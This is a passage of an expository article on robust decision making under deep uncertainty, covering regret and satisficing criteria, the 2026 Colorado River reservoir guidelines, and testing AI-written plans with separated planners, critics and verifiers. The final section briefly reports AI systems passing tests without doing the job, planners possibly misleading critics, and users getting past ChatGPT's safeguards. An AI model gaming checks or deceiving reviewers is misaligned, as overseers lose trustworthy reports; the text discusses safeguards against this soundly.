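A newer comparison by Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), found a much larger disagreement. They assembled 100 climate-economy models from published components, calculated the best path of emissions cuts under each, and tested every path in all 100 models. The path with the smallest maximum regret eliminates carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The path that maximizes average welfare, with every model equally likely, does so nearly thirty years later. Emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon too much caused four times as much regret, on average, as emitting that much too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as great.

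However, the thirty-year gap does not isolate the effect of aversion to regret. Rennels and colleagues also picked the path with the lowest average regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. But average regret ranks any fixed list of plans exactly as Laplace does if both use the same units. In the town's table, the best results average 75, so each plan's average regret is 75 minus its average result: 12.5 for A, 16.25 for B and 30 for C. A preference for low regret therefore cannot by itself explain why the lowest-average-regret path and the equal-probability path are decades apart. They may differ partly because the equal-probability path was not one of the 100 candidates.

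Whether the criteria disagree can depend on a single uncertainty. In a study from the EDHEC Climate Institute, three criteria that use no probabilities all favored a gradual increase in emissions cuts when the uncertainty was about economic growth or the cost of the cuts. With even a little uncertainty about climate damage, some of the criteria favored steeper cuts instead.

### Regret depends on the other plans

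Suppose a developer proposes plan D, a seafront resort with no wall, worth 130 in future 1 and nothing in the other three. The best result in future 1 rises from 100 to 130, which raises the regret of A, B and C there by 30. The largest regrets become 45 for A, 60 for B, 85 for C and 90 for D. The town switches from B to A because of a plan it rejects, although nothing about A or B has changed. Removing a plan can also change the ranking. With only A and B on the list, their largest regrets tie at 30.

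The same can happen with a relative performance goal. It cannot happen with maximin, Laplace or satisficing with a fixed goal, because each plan's score depends only on its own results.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a strong reason to use fixed goals. They compare it to the spoiler effect in elections, where a candidate with no chance of winning changes who wins. In planning, the list of options is partly arbitrary, since anyone can divide one plan into several variants. Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision makers want a choice that will not look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give that less weight, and add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no available plan could have prevented it, but every plan would have zero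 regret.

The advantage of relative goals in very harsh futures matters when the town is judging a single plan. When the town ranks several plans by the share of futures in which each meets a fixed goal, futures where every plan fails lower all the scores equally, so they don't change the ranking.

### A rule of its own?

In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose "robust satisficing" as a standard of rational choice in its own right. They argue that when uncertainty is severe, people should decide what outcome is good enough, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. The obvious alternative keeps expected value but replaces the single probability distribution with a set of distributions, which philosophers call imprecise probabilities.

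Suppose the town's experts agree only that future 4 has a probability between 10 and 40 percent and that the other three futures share the rest equally. A has the higher expected value when the probability of future 4 is below one in three, as it is over most of that range. Above one in three, B has the higher expected value, and at 40 percent B's is 53 and A's is 50.

Several rules exist for such cases. A permissive rule allows any plan that is best under at least one distribution in the set, so the town could choose A or B. Under maxmin expected utility, a cautious rule, the town compares the plans' lowest expected values and chooses B. Under Starr's rule, it chooses A because A is best over most of the range. Robust satisficing requires a goal, such as an expected value of at least 52. B meets this goal throughout the range, but A misses it once the probability of future 4 exceeds about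 38 percent, so the town chooses B. Robust satisficing is therefore an alternative to the other rules when applied to a set of probabilities, not another name for one of them.

Mogensen and Thorstad see some merit in robust satisficing. They compare the set of probability distributions to a committee. Under the permissive rule, any one member can approve a plan. Under the cautious rule, only the view of the member most pessimistic about a plan counts. Under robust satisficing, a plan is judged by how much of the committee finds it acceptable.

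Mogensen and Thorstad argue that it is better for members to approve every acceptable plan than to vote only for their favorite, as under Starr's rule, because similar plans split the vote when members can choose only one. A, the low wall, is best under 65 percent of all possible probability assignments, but if the town listed three slightly different versions of it, each might be best under only 22 percent, and B would win with 29. If members can approve several plans, the versions of A no longer take votes from one another. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that other voting systems, which use no threshold of acceptability, might be better than both approval voting and voting for a single favorite.

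A satisficing rule also needs a way to break ties. With a goal of 30, B and C both succeed in all four futures, though B is worth more in three of them. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest requiring robust success, then using other criteria to choose among the plans that achieve it.

Lempert objected that this focus on one rule is too narrow because robust decision making studies often compare several rules, and Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge his comments. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, asks whether such methods define what makes a decision right or are practical procedures that help institutions decide well. If they are practical procedures, evidence of their effectiveness matters more than axioms, and Mogensen and Thorstad think such evidence is scarce for decisions whose effects take decades to appear.

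### Does counting futures assume that they are equally likely?

If every future is equally likely, the share of futures in which a plan succeeds equals its probability of success. Critics can therefore say that robust satisficing rejects probabilities but reintroduces them by counting futures. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged a similar point in early work in the field. In 1972 they measured the robustness of a first step by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes it leaves open, and noted that this is Laplace's criterion with acceptable outcomes worth 1 and all others worth 0.

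How much the hidden weights matter depends on the plans. If the town's analysts include a second future just like future 4, the averages become 50 for A, 53 for B and 45 for C, and Laplace's choice switches from A to B. The satisficing choices in the earlier table do not change, and no other weighting would reverse them. With a goal of 65, B succeeds everywhere that A does and also in future 3, so B is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities are. The weights can change a satisficing choice when each plan succeeds in a future where the other fails. If another plan met the goal only in future 4, B would still succeed in more futures, three to one, but anyone who thought future 4 more likely than not should prefer the other plan.

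McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, measured how the choice of futures affects robustness in the shallow-lake problem. Changing the set of futures had a large effect on the plans' robustness scores but a fairly small effect on their order. They also describe an airport study in which the order reversed, with a fixed plan beating an adaptive one over a narrow range of future demand but losing to it over a wide range.

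A defender could count probability distributions instead of futures, as Starr did. Savage also objected to this, arguing that someone who gives equal weight to a 20 percent and a 60 percent chance of flooding should act as if the chance were 40 percent. By the same reasoning, giving equal weight to every possible distribution over the town's four futures amounts to giving each future a 25 percent chance, as Laplace's rule does.

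Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply to Savage's argument, which assumes that one distribution in the set is correct and that people are unsure which. If the evidence is too vague to support any single distribution, no member of the set is correct, and a measure of how many distributions make a plan acceptable is not a probability. They are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply does not work for anyone who counts futures, as most robust decision making studies do, because exactly one future will happen.

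The objection holds against ranking plans by their share of successful futures, at least when the plans fail in different futures. It is much weaker against scenario discovery, which leaves people to judge likelihood. The boxes that scenario discovery finds still depend somewhat on how analysts sampled the futures, but people do not have to make the final choice by counting successful futures.

### Info-gap theory and robust optimization

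Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory is also a way to find plans that are good enough, but it starts from a best estimate. A plan's robustness is the largest distance α such that the plan meets its goal in every future within α of that estimate. Suppose the town's best estimate is future 1, each later future is one step further away, and the goal is 65. A succeeds up to one step away and B up to two, so B is more robust. If the best estimate is future 4, no plan meets the goal even in that future. McPhail and colleagues consider the approach unsuited to deep uncertainty because it tests plans only outward from one expected future. It also assumes that uncertainty about every factor grows at the same rate. Robust decision making tests the whole ensemble and needs no best estimate.

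Robust optimization builds the criterion into the search for a plan. In its textbook form, an algorithm looks for the plan with the best worst case over a defined set of possible conditions. Water researchers use the term more broadly for any search that maximizes a robustness criterion, like the search across 50 futures that Bartholomew and Kwakkel tested on the lake. The alternative is to find good plans for each future separately and check their robustness afterwards. Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the robustness puzzle*, compared the two approaches using six criteria on an Australian reservoir and Lake Como. The choice of approach could make a significant difference when the futures varied widely, but how much depended on the criterion. Robust optimization requires people to choose a robustness criterion before they see any results, while robust decision making lets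 them see where each plan fails before they decide which failures to accept.

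## Use in water, transport and climate planning

In 2026 the US government used robustness tests to compare new rules for the two largest reservoirs on the Colorado River, Lake Powell and Lake Mead. The river supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico. A 1922 compact granted 7.5 million acre-feet a year each to the Upper Basin (mainly Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic meters, enough to cover an acre one foot deep. According to the Department of the Interior's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, the compact's shares were based on an estimated flow of about 18 million acre-feet a year. The flow averaged 12.9 million from 2000 to 2024, and use and evaporation together averaged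 13.1 million from 2020 to 2024.

Glen Canyon Dam releases water from Lake Powell through the Grand Canyon to Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam that supplies the Lower Basin of the Colorado River. The rules for these releases date from 2007 and expire in 2026, and both lakes have fallen to record lows under them. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, had to compare the alternatives in an environmental impact statement before adopting new rules. It published a draft in January 2026 and the final version in July.

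The summary of the final version, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), explains why the bureau did not rely on forecasts. The bureau has invested in streamflow prediction research since 2004, but predictions have improved only a little. It judged that the probabilistic projections in its earlier plans failed to convey the real risk and contributed to inadequate protection against the drought. The bureau had first used robust decision making with RAND in a 2012 study of the basin.

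### The alternatives and the futures

The draft compared five alternatives. The most important differences were in how much water Lake Powell would release and how far the government would cut deliveries from Lake Mead when water is short. They also differed in how users could store water they had saved and in what the reservoirs and water users above Lake Powell would contribute.

| Alternative | What mainly determines Powell's release | Usual yearly release (million acre-feet) | Largest planned cut (million acre-feet) |
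|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | A fixed target | 8.23 | 0.6 |
| Basic Coordination | Powell's water level | 7.0 to 9.5 | 1.48 |
| Supply Driven | 65 percent of the river's average natural flow over three years | 4.7 to 12.0 | 2.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | Both lakes' levels, ten-year average flow and Lower Basin deliveries | 4.7 to 10.8 | 3.0 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | Upper Basin storage and recent flow | 5.0 to 11.0 | 4.0 |

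The cuts include assumed reductions in deliveries to Mexico, which a separate treaty governs. No Action would largely return to pre-2007 practice, so the bureau also simulated a continuation of the current rules for comparison. Supply Driven came in two versions that treat Lake Powell identically. One relies more on the seniority of water rights to divide the cuts among Lower Basin users, and the other spreads the cuts in proportion.

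The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft, describes how analysts tested each alternative against 1,200 futures. They combined 400 streamflow sequences, designed to include conditions outside the historical record, with three possible initial storage levels. The simulator, which the bureau uses for long-term planning, calculated monthly reservoir levels, releases and river flows from January 2027 to December 2060. Other models used these results to estimate effects on electricity generation, water temperature, fish, dust and other resources. The draft reported more than 100 analyses of robustness and vulnerability across 17 kinds of resource.

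The bureau measured robustness as the share of futures that meet a performance goal (the satisficing criterion), partly because experts could set a suitable goal for each resource. A goal for a reservoir had to specify a quantity to track, a threshold, whether the quantity should stay above or below it, and how often it should do so.

### Keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet

One of the most important goals was to keep Lake Powell's surface more than 3,500 feet above sea level in every month. Below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam cannot generate electricity, and water has to leave through outlets that continued use may damage. The extra ten feet are a buffer. At 3,370 feet, no water can pass the dam.

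The Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Resources* (2026), another part of the draft, reports that Maximum Operational Flexibility met the goal in 87 percent of futures and Enhanced Coordination in 82 percent. The other alternatives met it in 25 percent (Basic Coordination), 24 percent (Supply Driven) and 20 percent (No Action).

The goal is strict, because a future counts as a failure if the lake is too low in even one of the simulation's 408 months. The two stronger alternatives still did better under a looser goal. When the lake had to stay above 3,500 feet in only 60 percent of months, they succeeded in at least 91 percent of futures, while each of the three weaker ones succeeded in at most 80 percent.

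To find out when each alternative fails, the analysts applied PRIM to one statistic at a time instead of several inputs at once, to make the results easy to interpret. They tried 15 statistics of the river's flow, including the driest single year, the wettest five years and the average over the whole period. For each statistic, the program tested the values from all 1,200 futures as thresholds and picked the one at which about 90 percent of the futures predicted to succeed did so. They then chose the statistic that best predicted failure across the alternatives.

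For the goal of keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet, that statistic was the average flow during the driest ten years of each simulation. Supply Driven and No Action were likely to fail if this average was below 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The threshold was 11.7 million for Basic Coordination, 8.9 million for Enhanced Coordination and 8.0 million for Maximum Operational Flexibility. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. The bureau concluded that the lake can reasonably be expected to fall below 3,500 feet under Supply Driven unless the future is wetter than the recent past.

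As with the town's flood wall, the condition for failure is more useful than the score of 24 percent. The score is low partly because more than three quarters of the streamflow sequences the analysts included contained a ten-year drought at least as dry as the threshold. The threshold depends much less on the mix of sequences, and people in the basin can compare it with a drought they remember.

The three alternatives that are vulnerable to a drought like the last one differ greatly and convincingly from the two that could withstand a drought about a quarter drier. The exact figures deserve less weight. Supply Driven's threshold is just above the worst drought on record and Basic Coordination's is just below it, but the thresholds differ by less than 2 percent and the two alternatives' scores were almost equal. The 90 percent rule also applies only to futures wetter than the threshold, so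 it doesn't mean that 90 percent of the drier futures fail.

### How the final results differ

The final statement added a sixth alternative, which the government preferred. It used 400 futures instead of 1,200 and reported scores for 2027 to 2039 rather than for the period to 2060. The table compares these scores with those in the draft summary, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Executive Summary* (2026). The goal was to keep Lake Mead above 975 feet in every month, 25 feet above the level at which Hoover Dam stops generating electricity.

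| Alternative | Powell, draft (percent) | Powell, final (percent) | Mead, draft (percent) | Mead, final (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 20 | 4 | 25 | 32 |
| Basic Coordination | 25 | 19 | 58 | 62 |
| Supply Driven, cuts by seniority | 24 | 35 | 71 | 69 |
| Supply Driven, cuts in proportion | 24 | 35 | 80 | 81 |
| Preferred, as simulated | – | 58 | – | 72 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 82 | 81 | 75 | 74 |
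| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 87 | 94 | 79 | 77 |

A shorter period should make the goals easier to meet, since any plan that keeps the lake high enough until 2060 also does so until 2039. But No Action's score for Lake Powell fell from 20 to 4 percent, so something else in the test must have become harder. The most likely cause is lower starting storage. In a letter to readers of the final statement, the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) reports that the basin was probably heading for its lowest snowpack on record. That spring the government had decided to release up to a million acre-feet of extra water from a reservoir upstream of Lake Powell, and had cut Lake Powell's own yearly release by 1.5 million acre-feet.

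The two strongest alternatives for Lake Powell kept their rankings, but Supply Driven moved well ahead of Basic Coordination. Maximum Operational Flexibility did best for Lake Powell, while the proportional version of Supply Driven did best for Lake Mead.

The final statement also gives new failure thresholds, which are not directly comparable with those in the draft because they use the average flow over the first ten years, 2027 to 2036. Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet at least once if flow averaged 12.5 million acre-feet or less under Supply Driven, 11.9 million under Basic Coordination, 10.1 million under the preferred alternative, 9.3 million under Enhanced Coordination, or 8.1 million under Maximum Operational Flexibility. Flow from 2016 to 2025 averaged 12.1 million, so a repeat of that decade would probably cause failure under Supply Driven and under the current rules,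 whose threshold was also 12.1 million.

The scores and thresholds rank Supply Driven and Basic Coordination in opposite orders. Supply Driven succeeds in more futures, but its threshold suggests that it is vulnerable to milder droughts. The two measures cover slightly different periods, and a threshold gives little indication of how many drier futures an alternative still succeeds in. A reader who saw only one of the measures could misjudge which alternative is safer.

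The Bureau of Reclamation considers failure under the preferred alternative "reasonably unlikely" in the first ten years, because the flow threshold for failure is about 15 percent below the driest ten years on record. The robustness score of 58 percent does not measure that likelihood. The bureau's judgment rests on the historical record, in which droughts since 2000 have repeatedly set new extremes. The bureau expects the ten years ending in 2026 to set another, at about 11.5 million acre-feet a year.

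### What protecting the reservoirs costs

The alternatives that protect Lake Powell best do so largely by releasing less water from it in dry years. In the driest category of futures, where flow averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year, the lake stays above 3,500 feet in 87 percent of months under Maximum Operational Flexibility, 72 percent under Enhanced Coordination, 62 percent under the preferred alternative, 35 percent under Supply Driven and 20 percent under Basic Coordination. Under critically dry conditions, the median yearly release is 5.1 million acre-feet under Enhanced Coordination, compared with 6.9 million under Basic Coordination, so less water reaches Lake Mead.

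Larger cuts in the Lower Basin can only partly offset the smaller inflow to Lake Mead. In the driest futures, even the three most protective alternatives leave the lake below 975 feet in about half of all months or more. Planned cuts are also partly meant to prevent a worse outcome, in which the lake falls so low that Hoover Dam physically cannot deliver much of the water and users face sudden, very large losses. The three alternatives are much better at avoiding this outcome.

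The preferred alternative is a compromise. In futures like the driest decade on record, it protects the lakes about as well as the strongest alternatives, while its average cuts are similar to those under Supply Driven. In drier futures, it releases more water from Lake Powell and protects the lake less well than Enhanced Coordination does. The simulations can show how much protection a given cut provides, but not how large a cut Arizona's farmers or Utah's cities should accept.

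### The decision of August 2026

The Bureau of Reclamation originally planned rules that would last about 20 years and expected the seven states to agree on them. Its *Description of Alternatives* (2026) recounts the negotiations. The Upper and Lower Basin states submitted rival proposals in March 2024 and revised them the following winter. The bureau ran preliminary simulations of both and concluded that neither was an adequate basis for operating the two reservoirs together. In 2025 all seven states considered the idea that became Supply Driven but did not fully agree on it. The draft statement therefore included it without naming any preferred alternative, to leave room for a deal. By the time the final statement appeared, the states were no longer considering the idea and still had no agreement.

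New rules had to be in place by October 1, 2026. On August 21 the Secretary of the Interior, Doug Burgum, adopted a ten-year framework for 2027 to 2036. It contains principles, limits and a procedure for writing more detailed guidelines. The government expects to renew those guidelines every two years unless the states agree on a longer term. Under the limits in the final statement, Lake Powell's yearly release can range from 5 to 12 million acre-feet, and cuts in the Lower Basin can reach 3 million acre-feet, or 40 percent of its share under the compact. If the bureau projects that Lake Powell will fall below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, it has to consult on further action.

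Burgum approved the first guidelines, for 2027 and 2028, on the same day. Western Water's *The Decision* (2026) reports yearly cuts of 760,000 acre-feet for Arizona, 440,000 for California and 50,000 for Nevada. Arizona bears about 60 percent of the 1.25 million total. The Lower Basin states had proposed a similar term in May 2026, with temporary guidelines through 2028 as a bridge to a longer agreement.

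Because the framework leaves most operating rules for later, the bureau could not simulate it directly. It instead simulated one set of rules that fits within the framework's limits, which it calls the Representative Preferred Alternative. The 58 percent score applies to that set of rules. Future guidelines could hold back more or less water, which would change their robustness. For 2029 onward, the simulation also assumes that cuts follow the seniority of water rights, although a new agreement could divide them differently.

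### What the analysis settled and what stayed political

The analysis made it hard to defend either returning to the old practice or keeping the current rules. It also showed that small cuts would not protect the reservoirs if the drought continued or worsened, and that no alternative would fully protect them in the driest futures. These results hold under quite different expectations about the climate, as long as one accepts the simulator and does not expect a much wetter river.

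It did not settle who should give up water. The Lower Basin states wanted mandatory cuts across the whole basin. The Upper Basin states replied that their users depend more directly on each year's runoff and already go short when the snowpack is poor. In a joint statement quoted in The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River’s next 10 years*, the Upper Basin states insisted that operations "be based on the river's actual supply" rather than on demand. The framework calls for voluntary contributions of up to 200,000 acre-feet a year from the Upper Basin, while cuts in the Lower Basin can be fifteen times as large. Western Water reports that state and local leaders welcomed the certainty for the next two years but still pressed for a lasting agreement among all seven states.

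Legal authority also limited the choice. Basic Coordination, the alternative designed to work without new agreements among water users, was among the least robust. Some parts of the other alternatives would require new agreements or new legal powers. The government may therefore be unable to carry out the best-scoring plan alone, and its robustness score does not reflect this unless the necessary agreements fail in some of the futures tested.

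The simulations also depend on assumptions about how people will behave. The Colorado River District, a public water agency in western Colorado, objected in its *Comments regarding Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell* (2026) that several alternatives in the draft relied on the Upper Basin saving up to 500,000 acre-feet a year. The simulations treated this water as available to stabilize the system, but the draft did not examine the environmental effects of saving it. The bureau replied in the final statement that nobody yet knows which conservation measures people will choose, so any federal decisions about them will need their own review.

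The district's complaint was about environmental law, but it also bears on the robustness scores, because Lake Powell will be lower than in the simulations if the saved water never arrives. Assumptions about behavior also matter at Lake Mead, where the two versions of Supply Driven scored 69 and 81 percent. The scores differ because the versions divide the cuts differently, which changes how much saved water the model assumes people will store and withdraw. The physical results therefore depend partly on the political question of who bears the cuts.

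The public took part mostly through written comments. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* page reports 18,127 submissions on the draft. Of these, 785 were unique, and most of the rest were form letters. People had also used a public web tool to enter more than 500 operating strategies, some of which influenced the alternatives.

### From studies to binding decisions

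*Meeting Climate, Mobility, and Equity Goals in Transportation Planning Under Wide-Ranging Scenarios* (Lempert, Syme and colleagues, 2020) tests the Sacramento region's long-range transport plan against climate, mobility and equity goals, as a demonstration of robust decision making. *A Climate Stress Test of Los Angeles' Water Quality Plans* (Tariq, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) examines whether measures to reduce pollution in the city's waters would still be adequate as the climate changes.

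An agency does not have to act on a demonstration that shows where its plan is weak. The Colorado analysis was more directly tied to a decision because it was part of an environmental review that the government had to complete before adopting new rules. The Bureau of Reclamation describes decision making under deep uncertainty as widely accepted in academic research, but points to only "several" applications that supported decisions outside academia. In the Colorado basin, the bureau followed the 2012 study with research projects on operating the two lakes. The 2026 statement was the first time it used the methods to inform a decision across many resources. To prepare, the bureau gave six training webinars for states, tribes and other parties in 2023, then held three to six meetings with experts on each resource to agree on what counted as acceptable performance.

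## The case for testing AI-written plans this way, and who does which part

The Bureau of Reclamation tested alternatives for the Colorado River that people had written, and those people could explain how each one was supposed to work. An AI system may propose a plan that none of its reviewers could have written and whose effects none of them can predict. Robustness tests might still let the reviewers judge it, because a simulator can run a plan that nobody understands.

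Suppose a city of a million people asks an AI system how to supply itself with water for the next 30 years. Under the resulting plan, the city would operate two reservoirs and an aquifer by a rule with several hundred conditions, buy water from farmers in dry years, change prices every month and replace old pipes in an order that puzzles its engineers. The engineers can read every line of the plan, but they can't predict what the rule will do in the eighth year of a drought. If they reject every plan they can't predict, they lose most of the benefit of asking an AI. If they accept this one because earlier plans from the same system worked, they are relying on a short record for a 30-year commitment.

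### How well AI systems plan long tasks

Most measurements come from software tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates their "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. Its current test has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. *METR Benchmarking*, Metavert's summary of METR's results as of October 2026, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early that year. The summary's table leaves out newer models, but the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, and at that pace it would grow fivefold in ten months.

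Some results go further. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, Ammann cites a test in which the same model rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. A human engineer would have needed an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

AI systems can therefore already plan and carry out weeks of software work. But software tasks often come with tests that the system can run as it goes, and a system can pass the tests without doing the job. On METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes to be illegitimate. There is good evidence that an AI system could write an elaborate water plan for a city, but such a plan produces its results over decades, so there cannot yet be evidence of how one turns out after 30 years.

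### Separating the planner from its judges

One response is to divide the work. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler criticizes the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that forms and carries out its own plans. He would have generative models write many different plans on request. Separate models would criticize and compare the plans, and people would choose one with those models' help. Other systems would then carry it out in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while monitors checked the results.

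The work is divided by role, and equally powerful models could fill every role. Drexler expects this division to make plans easier to inspect, because a planner has to write its plan down for other systems to carry out. He would treat a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. That rule would count against the city's plan, because its effects are unclear even though its instructions are clear.

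One reader of the proposal thought the process might be too slow for some tasks, and that even if each part behaved well, the whole could behave badly, for example if every part pressed for a larger budget. The same reader asked what the process added to giving an organization AI tools. That similarity to an organization with AI tools is an advantage for a water utility, which already separates the people who plan from those who audit and operate. A more serious problem is that a planner able to write an excellent plan may also be able to write one that misleads its critics, and critics built from similar models may share its blind spots. Separating the roles helps only if the critics can find out independently what the plan would do.

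In a later paper, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares the arrangement to human institutions, which keep large projects on course through delegation, accountability and review, without controlling what their members think.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) specifies the checking in more detail, dividing it into three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the model to produce either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

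The first two components correspond closely to the simulator and the performance goals in robust decision making. The verifier differs from an ensemble because, in its strongest form, it covers every case the model allows, not just the futures that someone ran. If the city's plan avoids shortages in all of 1,000 simulated futures, it could still fail in one that lies between two of them. A proof would rule that out, provided the model is right.

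Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can justify high confidence in the most dangerous systems. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They list simulation under varied conditions among the ways to strengthen experimental evidence, but don't count it as a guarantee. By their standard, a robustness test would be useful evidence about the water plan but wouldn't establish that it is safe.

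A proof also inherits the weaknesses of its model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification over n steps will do so in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The city's plan runs for 360 months. If the model's chance of being wrong in any month, ε, is 1 in 1,000, the proof guarantees only about a 70 percent chance of success. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee rises to about 96 percent. Nobody knows the right value of ε for a city's water over 30 years.

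Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. For instance, it can specify a set of possible human behaviors, and the verifier can check the plan against each, without predicting which will occur. Robust decision making likewise treats behavior as an uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. Finally, they argue, less convincingly, that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be acting in a world that can be modeled accurately enough. That suggests the planner could have a good model, but the city's reviewers need one too.

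Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he wrote as davidad, outlined an early version, and he still considers the programme an open agency architecture. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its output.

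The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped a planned effort to develop specialized AI because general models would probably soon have the same abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modeling and proof. Nora Ammann then succeeded him as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme canceled a planned funding round for physical systems and turned first to cybersecurity, where the need seemed most urgent. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

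The new plan still includes planning tools whose recommendations come with guarantees "relative to a formal model". For climate, epidemics and whole economies, Ammann suggests checking models for consistency instead of correctness, because the causal structure of these systems is uncertain. Formal proof may therefore cover the software that opens the city's valves much sooner than it covers how the city's farmers behave. Other researchers want AI systems to learn models that a formal checker can analyze, which *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents as a research vision.

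### The argument in seven premises

Robustness tests need less than a formal proof, and analysts can already run them on reservoirs and rivers. The case for using them on AI-written plans goes as follows:

1. People can state goals and tests for a plan that they could not have written.
2. The simulator is accurate enough for the decision, and independent of the planner.
3. The ensemble contains the futures that would ruin the plan.
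4. The planner did not fit the plan to the tests.
5. The tests do not discard good ambitious plans.
6. Reviewers understand the results.
7. People can notice in time any failures that the tests missed.

Conclusion: reviewers can accept or reject the plan on good grounds without forecasting exactly what it will cause.

Reviewers can test a plan this way without forecasting which future will come. They still need the simulator to be roughly right about what the plan would do in each future they run.

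The engineers also need fewer premises to reject a plan than to accept it. If the water plan empties both reservoirs in a repeat of a past drought, they can reject it even if the ensemble leaves out many other futures. Rejecting it requires only a sensible goal, a reasonable simulator and a correct reading of the result. Accepting it also depends on the third and fourth premises, because a missing future or a plan tailored to the tests can make a bad plan look good. If the fifth premise is false, the city loses a good plan without finding out.

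The seventh premise can make up for some weakness in the others. A city can tolerate more doubt about farm contracts it can cancel with a year's notice than about a $2 billion tunnel.

### Who controls each part of the test

The first premise is plausible because people often need less knowledge to judge a result than to produce it. Residents know dry taps are a failure, even if they could not design a pumping schedule. On the Colorado River, specialists in fish, dust and electricity set performance goals for their own subjects without having to design the rules for the dams.

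In the XLRM frame, someone has to choose the uncertainties, the levers and the model as well as the goals. An AI system can help with all four, but if the AI that wrote the plan controls any of them, it can make the plan look better than it is, even without intending to deceive anyone. Gaps in what it learned may produce matching gaps in the plan and in the test.

For the uncertainties (X), an AI system can quickly produce a much longer list than a committee would, with items such as the lifetime of pipes and the water demand of future data centers. People should keep the final say over the list and the ranges, and should consult others who know the water system from different experience, including the farmers.

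Suppose the water plan is tested in 1,000 futures, with farmers selling water whenever the city asks in every one, and it succeeds in 930. The planner may have learned from records in which every sale went through. A reviewer who grew up on a farm doubts that anyone would sell during a severe drought, which occurs in 300 of the futures. The analysts rerun those 300 with no sales, and the plan fails in 250. That farmers will sell is a load-bearing assumption, meaning that the plan fails if it proves false. The original test could not reveal this, however many futures it included, because the assumption was the same in all of them.

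For the levers (L), an AI system can search combinations of actions that no engineer would have time to consider, but people have to decide which actions the city may take. *YUKTI* (Mishra, 2026) describes software that turns written descriptions of a decision into optimization problems, and gives a simulated example about marketing a cancer drug. Rules on consent, approved content and how often to contact doctors left only 312 of 1,296 possible actions permissible, and ruled out the plan that had scored best without them.

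People also have to check each action for side effects. The water plan pumps heavily from the aquifer in droughts, which could dry up village wells outside the city. If the planner describes the pumping only as a source of 40 million liters a day, the simulator will calculate the added supply but not the effect on the wells. The definition of guaranteed safe AI would not necessarily prevent this, because it requires the world model to cover only the effects relevant to the safety specification. A model that omits the wells can still meet the definition if the specification doesn't include them.

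For the relationships (R), an AI system can write a working simulator and help calibrate it. People should still choose which simulator to use, and it should be one that the planner neither wrote nor adjusted. A planner that overestimates how fast the aquifer refills will tend to write a plan that relies on that rate, and if it also writes the simulator, the same mistake will make the plan look successful. Running more futures would only repeat the mistake. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of research on the models that AI systems use for planning, finds that unsafe decisions can result from errors in observing, evaluating or updating as well as from inaccurate predictions.

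For the measures (M), an AI system can point out where two aims conflict and turn a vague aim into something a computer can calculate. People have to choose the measures and the thresholds, because these determine whose losses count. If the goal is to meet 95 percent of the city's demand every month, a plan can pass while a district with 5 percent of the demand gets no water. A second goal for the worst-served district would prevent this.

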